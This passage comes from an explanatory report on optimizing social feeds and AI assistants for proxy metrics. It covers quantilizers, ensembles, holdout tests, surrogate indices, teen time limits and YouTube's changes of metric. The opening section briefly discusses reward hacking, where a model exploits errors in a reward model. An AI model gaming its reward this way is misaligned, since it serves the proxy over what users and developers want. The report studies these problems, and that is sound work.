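A quantilizer limits the ratio directly. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as an alternative to maximizing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts with a trusted source of actions, such as human behavior. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. No action is more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the source. If the source would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1% will do so at most one time in 10,000. The LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* explains Taylor's proof that quantilizing achieves the highest possible proxy score for any given limit on how many times likelier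 an action can become.

Best-of-n has a similar limit. Picking the best of 100 samples can make an answer at most 100 times as likely, so a small n also limits the risk of rare disasters. Neither method helps with bad behavior that is common in the source, and even one failure in 10,000 is a lot for a product with millions of users.

Ensembles make the proxy's errors harder to exploit without changing how much it is optimized. A developer trains several reward models and, for instance, counts only the lowest score. Suppose three models give one answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The first answer has the higher average, but the second wins on the lowest score because one model scored the first one low. This method fails when all the models make the same mistake, which is likely if they were trained on the same data. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and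 colleagues whose title states its finding that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### Facebook's removal of comments and shares

Limiting a proxy is simpler in feeds, where engineers can cap a term in the value function or set its weight to zero. In the earlier two-post example, capping the comment term was enough to rank the guide above the quarrel. Setting the term's weight to zero also ranks the guide first, with a score of 0.10 to the quarrel's 0.05, but it discards any information comments carry about good conversations.

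Facebook took this second route for political posts. In August 2021, it began expanding tests that put "less emphasis" on how likely someone was to comment on or share such posts (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021, *Political Content in Feeds*). The change was larger than that phrase suggests. "We take away all weight by which we uprank a post" based on those two predictions, reads an internal document reported by the Wall Street Journal and quoted in Techdirt's *Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible*. Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022.

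Facebook's head of ranking said the downsides of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics, according to a news report in the records of the U.S. Congress (2021). The report also describes an internal account that Mark Zuckerberg had rejected a similar fix for content in general.

Little public information is available about the effects. Stepanov and Gupta report, without giving figures, that users with the new ranking said they saw less content they did not find valuable, and that the change reduced political content in feeds. Facebook had also started to count predicted negative feedback on political posts, so the tests don't isolate the effect of removing comments and shares from the ranking. According to Techdirt, use of Facebook fell by an unspecified amount. The share of American users who thought Facebook had a negative effect on politics stayed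 at around 60%.

The more dramatic figures come from a different policy. In late 2021, Zuckerberg and Meta's board decided to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible, according to the Wall Street Journal report excerpted by Election Law Blog. Views of high-quality news publishers fell more than views of less trusted sources, and complaints about misinformation rose. The Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs* reports that engagement for traditional outlets such as CNN and Fox News dropped by 40% to 60%. Zuckerberg ended this policy by June 2022. It demoted posts because of their topic, whereas the earlier change only stopped rewarding political posts for attracting comments and shares. Because the two policies overlapped, general trends such as the unchanged 60% can't be attributed to either one.

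There is therefore very little field evidence for limiting optimization. Cunningham and colleagues mention two other platforms that changed their ranking for civic and health content, but give no results. KL penalties are common in training assistants, but the experiments described here tested them in simulations or with a reward model in place of people. There seems to be no published test in which a company changed only how strongly a real product optimized a metric and then measured whether users were better off.

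It's also unclear whether Facebook's change is still in force. In January 2025, Meta announced a new approach to political content, and Iyer (2025) asked in *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* whether the company would bring back the incentives it had removed. In *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, Meta promises to treat politics "more like other types of content" but gives no weights for comments or shares.

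## Holdout groups and long-term outcome measures

A company can tell whether it has pushed a metric too far only by measuring the outcome it actually wants, and that usually takes longer than a test runs. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities said about this problem at a workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less.

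### Why two weeks can mislead

People react to a tempting headline at once but take longer to conclude that an app wastes their time. According to the workshop participants, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to have half of its final effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test detects only 28% of it.

Suppose a change promotes clickbait. It immediately raises the number of daily active users by 0.5%, because people find more to click on, but it also slowly drives people away, which eventually reduces that number by 1%. The net effect is +0.22% after two weeks, zero after a month, and −0.5% in the long run. A team that decides after two weeks will ship the change and report a gain. Later tests won't reveal the mistake, because they compare new ideas with a product that already includes the clickbait.

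To measure a change's long-term effects, a company can keep a random holdout group, for example 1% of users, on the old version after everyone else gets the new one, and compare the two groups months later. The holdout can cover a single feature or everything a team ships in half a year. A holdout that covers all of a team's changes shows whether the gains reported after each test add up to a real improvement, but if they don't, it doesn't show which change was responsible.

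### Cases in which the result changed

Sigerson and colleagues collected published examples, several of which appear in the table.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after 1 month | Lower overall activity after 2 years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after 3 weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout group after 3 months |
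| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Time spent down | Time spent up after a year |
| Pinterest added badges | Daily active users up 7% | Daily active users up 2.5% |

In Facebook's case, the most important terms demoted clickbait and "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show advertising. From the first month's results alone, Facebook would have concluded that these terms reduced activity and had to be justified on other grounds. The later result suggests that they made up for that loss. Cunningham and colleagues take that result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz and don't say how large the decline was, so the sizes of the two effects can't be compared. The YouTube figures come from a company executive quoted in another book.

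Most tests don't reverse like this. Microsoft researchers wrote in 2012 that they could not find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The workshop participants also thought that reversals were rare and that the literature exaggerates them because they make good stories. But they named three exceptions: aggressive monetization in games, some pricing tests, and changes to signals of content quality or relevance. The last group includes many of the remedies for engagement ranking, so short tests are less reliable for these remedies than for most changes.

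The evidence that reversals are rare is also incomplete, because companies usually stop a test early if the results look very bad and keep long holdouts mainly for their most important changes. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is still scarce.

### Twitter's chronological holdout

When Twitter introduced ranked timelines in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on chronological ones. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of 4% of the other users. The chronological group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts by the time of the study.

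Cunningham and colleagues report that the chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. This suggests that the extra use from ranking persists as the novelty fades. The difference is larger than the drop of about a fifth in time spent on Facebook in Meta's three-month election experiment, although posts seen and time spent are different measures.

Researchers can also use a holdout to answer questions that nobody had in mind when it began. Huszár and colleagues used this one to measure how ranking changed the reach of politicians' tweets. In six of the seven countries they studied, ranking helped the largest mainstream party on the right more than its counterpart on the left. In Canada, for instance, it increased the reach of Conservatives' tweets by 167% and Liberals' by 43%.

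*Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) examined insults and other abuse that did not break Twitter's rules. Such posts made up a slightly smaller share of ranked timelines than of chronological ones, but people with ranked timelines saw more of them in total because they saw more posts. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the rate was about 8% higher in the chronological group. That group saw 38% fewer posts, which implies about a third less abuse per day (0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67). Whether ranking made Twitter more abusive therefore depends on whether one measures the share or the total.

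None of these numbers says which group was better off, because even a five-year holdout only makes a measure of use more reliable.

### Predicting the long run from early results

Since few tests can run for months, companies try to predict long-run effects from early ones. The standard method is the surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Surrogate Index*. It needs a short experiment and a separate set of historical data in which both early behavior and the long-run outcome are known. The analyst then

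1. uses the historical data to fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from early behavior and background characteristics
2. applies the model to everyone in the experiment
3. subtracts the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treatment group

In a linear model, this means multiplying each early effect by a coefficient and adding the results. Suppose that in past data, each extra active day in the first two weeks goes with 8 more active days over the next six months, and each extra click goes with 0.02 more. If a new ranking raises early activity by 0.01 days per user and clicks by 3 per user, the predicted long-run gain is 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14 active days per user.

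The prediction is only valid if early behavior captures everything through which the change affects the long-run outcome. Athey and colleagues call this assumption surrogacy and write it as

W ⊥ Y | S, X

Here W is whether a user got the change, Y is the long-run outcome, S is early behavior, and X is the user's background. The formula requires that, among users with the same background and early behavior, those who got the change do as well in the long run as those who didn't.

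Clickbait violates this assumption. If the 3 extra clicks in the example come from misleading headlines, and each one actually reduces active days by 0.05, the true effect is 0.08 − 0.15 = −0.07. The index predicts a gain when the true effect is a loss, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. More generally, a permanent change to a ranking keeps affecting users after the test ends, so early behavior can't account for all of its effect.

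The method also assumes comparability, meaning that early behavior predicts the long-run outcome in the same way in the historical data as in the experiment. The link between early behavior and the long-run outcome in the historical data must also be causal. People with a lot of free time use an app heavily both this week and six months from now, so a model can wrongly attribute their later use to their early use. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), this kind of confounding makes surrogate methods overestimate long-run effects.

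The two datasets can't show whether surrogacy holds, because the experiment lacks the long-run outcome and the historical data don't record who got the change. Only a long experiment can test it. Athey and colleagues used a job-training program in California that had tracked participants for nine years. They hid the long-run results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. With six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records, they came close to the true nine-year effect on employment, and their standard errors were 35% smaller than if they had waited for the long-run results. This success may not carry over to recommender systems, because a job-training program ends while a ranking keeps affecting users.

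### How well this works on platforms

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested the method on 200 experiments at Netflix with 1,098 variants. They used data from the first 14 days to predict each variant's effect over 63 days, and the predicted and measured effects agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time. Most variants had no significant effect, though, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would also have been right most of the time.

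Of the variants that would have been launched based on the 14-day index, 79% also showed a significant gain over 63 days, and none was significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65% of all the variants with a significant 63-day gain. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix would need to run about 53% more short tests to find as many improvements as it would with 63-day tests, but that shorter tests could free up capacity for up to 300% more.

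This is good evidence for short tests at Netflix, but weaker evidence about slow harm. The 63-day outcome was an average over all 63 days, so the first 14 days made up 22% of it, and that overlap creates some agreement between the short and long measures. Two months may also be too short, because Facebook's quality-term result was still positive after one month and negative only at the two-year reading.

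*Targeting for long-term outcomes (2020)* covered a longer period and reported that, after the first month of data, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But choosing whom to target by revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing policy. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the study had little statistical power to tell whether targeting by the index worked as well as targeting by the true outcome would have.

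The workshop participants preferred simple predictions to elaborate ones. They often found it hard to improve on using a metric's early value to predict its later value, such as using daily active users in the first week to predict daily active users later. Managers also want to know why a prediction moved, and they may not be able to tell from a complicated model.

Some companies now learn from their own past experiments instead of from users' ordinary behavior. Sigerson and colleagues mention a 2026 case study from Meta, which uses past experiments to build a model of long-run changes. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. For each new test, its method finds past experiments whose effects developed similarly over the first 20 days and uses them to predict the new test's effect on day 55. Because the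 method works with effects instead of individual users' behavior, it doesn't require the surrogacy assumption. It predicted better than versions of the surrogate index restricted to the same aggregated data.

However, each past experiment provides only one data point per metric, and most companies have run few long experiments. Chance can also make early effects seem to predict late ones across experiments. If a treatment group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will look better both early and late, even if the change did nothing. Analysts can avoid this problem by splitting each experiment's users at random and taking the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other.

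Goodhart's law applies to surrogates too. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds day 7 activity predicts day 60 activity and then sends everyone a notification every seven days.

### Why well-being rarely decides a launch

The usual goal of these predictions is a business outcome, and the problem Sigerson and colleagues treat as typical is to predict daily active users after six months. A company could track users' well-being in the same way, but the typical effect of a ranking change on it, below 0.05 standard deviations, is hard to detect. For an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the 5% significance level, each group needs

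n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. The table also shows how many people the company would have to ask if 2% of them answered.

| Effect (standard deviations) | Answers per group | People asked per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 314,000 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 872,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 7.9 million |
| 0.001 | 15.7 million | 785 million |

A large platform can easily collect 17,400 answers once, but not for each of 10,000 experiments. Most experiments also test small changes. Suppose a team ships 50 changes in a year, and each lowers well-being by 0.001 standard deviations. Detecting any one of these effects would take 15.7 million answers per group. If the effects add up, a holdout group that received none of the changes would score 0.05 standard deviations higher than other users, a difference detectable with 6,300 answers per group. Well-being is therefore a much better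 measure for a yearly holdout than for a launch decision.

Facebook came close to this with its 2018 survey of 100,000 people, which compared users who had the "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group held out from it for six months. The survey did not detect an effect on well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 standard deviations, so a large average effect is unlikely. Another internal document, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, describes measures of users' feelings about the company as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

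An average can hide serious harm to a small group of users. If a change lowers well-being by 0.3 standard deviations for 5% of users and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect is 0.015 standard deviations, which takes about 70,000 survey responses per group to detect. If the company already knows who the vulnerable 5% are, 175 responses per group from them would be enough. Surveys also miss people who have quit, and those may be the people the product harmed most.

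Results from narrower questions are easier for a company to act on because they point to a particular problem. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact with strangers but found it hard to raise general well-being. Meta has run a regular survey that asks users about specific experiences in the past week, such as bullying, and in 2020 Instagram found that recent changes had reduced the severity of reported bullying compared with a holdout group.

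### What a holdout can't show

On a social network, the holdout group and the ranked group influence each other. Users in Twitter's chronological group saw posts that other users had found through ranking and then shared. Huszár and colleagues expect this to shrink the differences between the groups, so their results probably understate the effects of ranking.

Like other experiments on individual users, a holdout also doesn't measure how creators react to the ranking. Creators write for the ranked feed that 99% of the audience sees, so the 1% in the holdout read the same posts in a different order.

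The product also changes while the holdout runs. Twitter used the differences between its groups to improve the ranking, so the 38% gap in posts seen reflects years of adjustments as well as the original switch from chronological order. Long holdouts also create extra work for engineers, who have to keep the old version working.

### Withholding a change thought to be safer

A holdout group goes without a change the company believes is better, which matters more when the change is a safety feature than when it is a new button. In 2021, TikTok began testing an algorithm change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, and withheld it from 10% of its US users. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that the group included about 15 million people and that the purpose was to find out whether the change reduced time on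 the app. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. The safeguards "did not take effect on this user by design", according to an internal review quoted in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026). This doesn't establish that the change would have prevented the death.

In August 2026, two US senators accused TikTok of knowingly withholding "a critical safety measure". New York's attorney general has since added the experiment to a lawsuit against the company. The state also alleges that TikTok ran "ghost" and "placebo" tests on children and teenagers, according to The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026). Such a test would be worse than an ordinary holdout if some of them believed they had turned on a working protection, because they might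 otherwise have taken other precautions. TikTok confirmed that some users in its tests keep the original experience but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

There is a reasonable case for some holdouts of this kind. By exposing a random group to more clickbait, Facebook learned that demoting clickbait was good for business, which made the demotion easier to defend inside the company. Medical researchers accept a similar tradeoff when experts are unsure which treatment is better. In TikTok's case, the reported uncertainty was about how much the safeguard would reduce engagement, which is a weak reason to leave people without it.

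The group was also much larger than necessary. Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026), a newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says the internal review recommended shrinking it to below 1%. With about 150 million US users, a 10% holdout can detect an effect of 0.0008 standard deviations, and a 1% holdout can detect 0.0023. For the share of users who open the app on a given day, 0.0023 standard deviations is at most 0.12 percentage points. A 1% holdout would have given TikTok about a third of the precision and left 13.5 million fewer people without the safeguard. TikTok could also have excluded minors from the holdout, but it would then have learned less about how the change affected them.

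## Hidden like counts, break reminders and time limits

The safeguard that TikTok withheld from its holdout group changed which videos the app recommended. Many other tools for teenagers change only the interface around the recommendations. Hiding like counts removes a social signal that people use to compare posts. Break prompts and delays interrupt a session, and time limits apply to total daily use.

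The effect of such a tool depends largely on whether it is on by default or has to be turned on in settings, and on whether it blocks further use or only reminds users to stop.

| Tool | What it changes | Who turns it on | Can the user carry on anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden like counts (Instagram, 2021) | Social signal | The user | Yes, by showing the counts again |
| "Take a break" prompt (Instagram) | Session | Default for teenagers since 2024 | Yes, with a swipe |
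| Delay before an app opens (one sec) | Session | The user | Yes, after a short wait |
| 60-minute limit (TikTok) | Daily total | Default for under-18s | Yes, with a passcode |
| Two-hour limit (Instagram and Facebook) | Daily total | Default for under-18s in the US under a 2026 settlement | Only if a parent allows it |

### Project Daisy

In November 2019, Instagram and Facebook announced Project Daisy, which hid a post's like count from everyone except its author. The companies wanted to make teenagers less anxious about likes. According to internal documents, the project would also signal that the company "cares about wellbeing". Cunningham and colleagues report that in an internal Instagram study, hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

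*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* (2023), a draft paper from Harvard based on leaked documents, gives more detailed results. After seven weeks, younger Instagram users with hidden like counts compared their likes with other people's less often than the control group did (an average answer of 2.44 against 2.64). They also cared slightly less about the likes they received. But they felt no better when looking at their feeds (3.51 against 3.52).

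The draft nevertheless concludes that the project had positive effects on teenagers' well-being. This conclusion seems to rest on a different question, about whether hiding counts would make Instagram better or worse "for you personally". The average answer was 3.30 in the test group and 3.12 in the control group. People can prefer an app without public counts and still feel the same after using it.

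Both age groups also lost some useful information, because they found it harder to see which posts were popular. One participant said a meme with a hundred thousand likes might be worth reading when others weren't.

The same documents show what hiding the counts cost Instagram.

| Metric | Change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% | ±0.9 |
| Ad clicks | −0.92% | ±0.30 |
| Ad impressions in the feed | −0.06% | ±0.19 |
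| Time spent | −0.29% | ±0.24 |
| Likes | −1.16% | ±0.32 |
| Comments | −2.13% | ±0.70 |

People saw about as many ads as before but clicked on fewer. The documents support the claim that Project Daisy reduced revenue, but the loss could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.9%. Facebook's test, which covered only Australia, could not detect a revenue loss of this size (−0.23%, ±2.29). Among teenagers on Instagram, likes and comments fell, but time spent did not change significantly.

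Meta's researchers tentatively recommended launching hidden like counts on Instagram in March 2020. They called it "a judgment call" and cited enthusiastic reactions from policymakers, journalists and academics. In a later document, this recommendation was weighed against blocking the launch because the feature had missed commercial targets, including one for revenue. Instagram launched it in May 2021 as a setting that users had to turn on, and explained that some people had found the missing counts annoying. Revenue was part of the discussion, but because users' reactions were mixed, the documents don't establish that it decided the outcome.

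### What the default decides

Making hidden like counts optional removed most of their effect. According to a 2021 internal Meta document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72% of users hid their like counts when they had to turn the feature on, while 35% left them hidden when it was on by default. The document became public through a lawsuit by Massachusetts.

If the benefit and the cost both grow in proportion to the number of people who hide the counts, the optional version would reduce negative comparison by about 0.014% across all users, instead of 2%, and revenue by 0.007%, instead of 1%. With the feature on by default, the reductions would be 0.7% and 0.35%. The few people who look for the setting may benefit more than average, but even if they benefited ten times as much, negative comparison would fall by only about 0.14% across all users.

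The 35% also implies that about 65% of people brought the counts back when Instagram hid them. So the argument for hiding them by default can't be that most users want this but never find the setting. The case for hiding them by default is stronger for groups that benefit more from it, such as teenagers who often compare themselves with their peers.

Optional tools usually have low uptake. Most platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said only a few percent of their users used any ranking control other than following accounts. One platform increased participation up to tenfold by making a control easier to find. Young users in particular rarely change their settings, and some told Meta they found adjusting their notifications "overwhelming".

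Instagram's "take a break" prompt shows the same pattern, according to *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* (Ortutay, 2026). Very few teenagers used the prompt when they had to turn it on themselves. Since 2024, it has been on by default in Teen Accounts, the restricted version of Instagram for minors, but teenagers can swipe it away. Turning a prompt on by default guarantees that users will see it, but they may not follow it.

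### Why prompts do so little

In 2023, TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they have to enter a passcode to keep watching. Average use among teenagers fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to internal documents from a lawsuit by Kentucky, described in NPR's *TikTok executives know about app's effect on teens, lawsuit documents allege* (2024).

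If teenagers averaged 108.5 minutes a day, they spent an average of at least 48.5 minutes a day beyond the first hour, so the limit removed at most about 3% of the time it was supposed to prevent. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," and TikTok appears from the documents to have judged the tool largely by its effect on public trust.

The model by Kleinberg and colleagues, with its impulsive and reflective selves, helps explain the result. In the earlier example, with moreishness at 0.8, a user wants 10 items, scrolls through 4 unwanted ones on impulse, and gets a benefit of 1 from the visit. If a pause after one item in four gives the reflective self a chance to leave, the probability of continuing on impulse falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The user sees 1.5 unwanted items, and the benefit rises to 3.5.

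But that only works if the reflective self responds. If the user swipes the pause away without thinking nine times out of ten, the probability falls only to 0.78, the visit shrinks from 14 items to 13.5, and the benefit rises to just 1.45. A prompt is meant for people who are scrolling without thinking, but they are also the most likely to dismiss it without thinking. Repetition probably makes this worse, since swiping the prompt away can become a habit too.

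In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law (cited in *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026). It also criticized time tools that are easy to dismiss. Chatbots have adopted similar prompts, such as the break reminders ChatGPT shows during long sessions.

Instagram's Teen Accounts remind users to leave the app after 60 minutes, and under-16s need a parent's permission to change that setting, according to TechDaily's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits*. Teenagers can still ignore the reminder, so requiring permission to change it doesn't make it a time limit.

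Outside tests suggest that many protections for teenagers don't work as described. For *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), the former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar worked with academic researchers and child-safety groups to test 47 of Instagram's safety tools. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer available, 9 were useful but limited, and 8 worked as described. Meta disputed the findings, and some of the organizations involved campaign for stricter rules. The tests checked whether the tools functioned but didn't measure their effect on teenagers' use or well-being. Ortutay reports that another group, the Cybersafety Research Center, has since audited dozens of tools from Meta and other companies and also found that most fell short.

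### Limits that people set for themselves

Time limits may still work despite TikTok's result. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave about 2,000 American adults an Android app that tracked their phone use. Some could also use it to set daily limits for other apps, with any changes taking effect the next day. The researchers let some participants postpone a limit immediately, made others wait up to 20 minutes first, and didn't let others postpone it at all.

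Over 12 weeks, access to these limits reduced use of social media, browsers and YouTube by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. That is about 15 times the drop reported in TikTok's documents, although the two figures cover different apps and age groups. Nobody paid participants to set a limit, so the reduction suggests that many wanted to use their phones less and had trouble doing so unaided. The next-day rule matters because it lets people decide on a limit in advance and prevents them from reversing it on impulse in the middle of a session.

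The experiment also offered another randomly chosen group $50 for each hour by which they reduced their average daily use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, their use was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence that social media use is partly a habit, so using it less now makes it easier to use it less later. They estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, but this figure comes from a model fitted to the results and depends on its assumptions.

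Even a short delay can help people who want one. The app one sec makes users wait a few seconds before opening an app such as Instagram, then asks whether they still want to open it. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 of the app's users for six weeks. These users gave up 36% of their attempts to open the apps they had chosen, and by the sixth week they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first. Together, the two effects reduced openings by 57%.

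A separate experiment with 500 people compared the parts of the intervention. Offering a way to back out had the largest effect and the delay also helped, but a message asking people to reflect did not. This fits the view that prompts fail when they only add advice. However, the six-week study had no control group, one of the researchers developed the app, and people who open an app less often don't necessarily spend proportionally less time on it.

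People who install one sec or join a study about phone use may also be unusually eager to cut down. The economists' random assignment shows that the limits worked for their participants, but not that they would work equally well for a teenager who never asked for them. A platform could still let everyone choose a limit in advance, for example by asking new users how long they want to spend each day and making that answer hard to change in the moment. This would avoid both the low uptake of a hidden setting and the resentment an imposed limit might cause.

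### How much well-being could improve

These tools should improve well-being, and less use is only a proxy for that. In an experiment published in 2025, Allcott and colleagues paid about 35,000 people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 American election. People who left for six weeks scored better on an index of happiness, anxiety and depression than those who left for one week, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. If six weeks away from Instagram improves mood that little on average, cutting use by a minute and a half a day will have no detectable effect.

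Stricter interventions can have larger effects. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (2025), Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues asked 467 volunteers to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, while calls and text messages still worked. On average, participants improved on all three outcomes in the title, and 91% improved on at least one. But the volunteers knew what the block was supposed to do, which can influence how people report their mood. The block also covered far more than social media, so the result is weak evidence of what a daily limit on one app would achieve.

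### A limit that only a parent can lift

In August 2026, Meta agreed to much stricter limits in a settlement with 48 US states. Ortutay reports that users under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day, which can be turned off only with a parent's permission, and will lose access from midnight to 6 a.m. Meta will also hide like counts for them, seven years after it announced Project Daisy. *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) specifies that the two hours cover Instagram and Facebook combined. It also describes breaks that become longer and more prominent, after 15 minutes of continuous use and after 60 and 90 minutes in total. The 60- and 90-minute breaks are mandatory full-screen interruptions, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

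A two-hour cap affects only teenagers who would otherwise spend more than two hours on the two apps. Those who reach the cap can switch to TikTok or YouTube, which the settlement doesn't cover, so measuring time on Meta's apps alone would overstate the reduction in their total time on social media. According to the Daily Journal, the judge who approved the settlement worried about ways around the controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't monitor their accounts.

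There are no results yet. The changes to teenagers' accounts are due within four to six months of the settlement, and the first, an option to turn off Instagram's algorithm, took effect in early December (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*).

### The same ranking behind a different screen

The time limits don't change what the feed is optimized for. Béjar compared the two-hour cap to allowing a child two hours of cigarettes a day, because the recommendations that make Instagram hard to put down stay the same. According to TechDaily, Meta says, "We do not goal on teen time spent today." But a company can stop using time spent as a team's goal and still rank posts by predicted engagement.

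A hard cap could weaken the outer loop a little. If a teenager has to stop at two hours with either version of the feed, an A/B test won't show that one version would have kept that person scrolling for three. But the test can still favor a version that raises another teenager's use from one hour to two.

Interface changes can also affect ranking by changing the user behavior that ranking models learn from. In June 2024, X hid the names of people who like a post, and *When "Likers" Go Private* (2026) investigates whether people then gave more likes to posts that are risky to endorse in public, such as political ones. If they did, X's models would learn to predict more likes for such posts and rank them higher, even with the same weights. This would be an improvement only if private likes reflect what people value, rather than merely what they would be embarrassed to admit.

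The option to turn off Instagram's algorithm does change the ranking, but only for teenagers who choose it. Research at Twitter in 2022, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that between 1% and 10% of users had opted out of its algorithmic feed. The settlement requires Meta to show teenagers clear prompts about the choice, which may increase the share who opt out. Josh Golin, who directs the child-safety group Fairplay, was disappointed that the states did not make Meta turn off recommendation algorithms for teenagers by default.

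## Whether replacement metrics get gamed in turn

Most remedies for engagement ranking add another measure, such as a survey prediction or a bridging score. That measure is also a proxy, and it can fail in three ways:

- The ranking model exploits its errors. The items with the highest scores include those the metric overrates most.
- Creators adapt to it. They learn what the metric rewards and produce more of that, whether or not users benefit.
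- The company selects the version that suits growth. It can try many wordings, weights and thresholds, and keep those that cost the least use.

An A/B test can reveal exploited errors within weeks if the company also asks users about what they see. Neither an A/B test nor a holdout can reveal how creators adapt. Usually, only internal documents reveal selection by the company. YouTube and Facebook have each replaced their main metric, and all three problems appear in their histories.

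### YouTube: clicks, watch time, satisfaction

In 2011 YouTube's recommender maximized clicks. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) gives the example of a user looking for footage of a fight. The thumbnail showed a punch, but the video showed a man in his living room talking about the fight. The user tried several such videos, and the recommender counted each click as a success. Some creators exploited this, including the "Reply Girls" discussed by WNYC Studios, who gamed YouTube's suggestions with irrelevant videos.

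On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Views fell by about 20% in a day, but just as many people visited the site. By May, average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. The change dealt with videos that people click on and then abandon, and some makers of misleading videos lost their income.

Creators soon adapted. In a 2012 post, YouTube said some had shortened their videos so that viewers would finish them, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes of viewing. It told both groups that this would not work because YouTube was optimizing for the length of the whole viewing session.

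Watch time was also flawed, because it counted an hour of conspiracy theories as much as an hour of language lessons. According to Bloomberg, Susan Wojcicki embraced a target of a billion hours a day when she took over YouTube in 2014, and the site reached it in October 2016. YouTube rejected a Google engineer's proposal to stop recommending videos "close to the line" of its removal policy. Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that critics inside and outside the company blamed watch time for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos.

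YouTube disputes part of this. In a 2021 account of its recommendations, it wrote that flat-earth videos get few views and that it had no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average. But a personalized ranking can promote a video that does well with the viewers who receive it, even if the video doesn't do well on average.

In 2016 YouTube changed its recommendations to "focus on satisfaction". It now measures "valued watchtime", which counts only videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. A model predicts the ratings of viewers who weren't surveyed, and YouTube checks its predictions against survey answers kept out of the training data. Valued watchtime addresses late-night viewing that people regret, but not false videos that they enjoy. YouTube concedes that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming the Earth is flat. Bergen and Shaw cite a channel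 that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy and whose latest videos had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes.

YouTube has people rate the quality of videos under published guidelines, trains software to extend their ratings to all videos, and demotes those the software classifies as borderline. After this began in 2019, the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70%. The figure relies on YouTube's own classification, so it leaves out any borderline videos the software misses.

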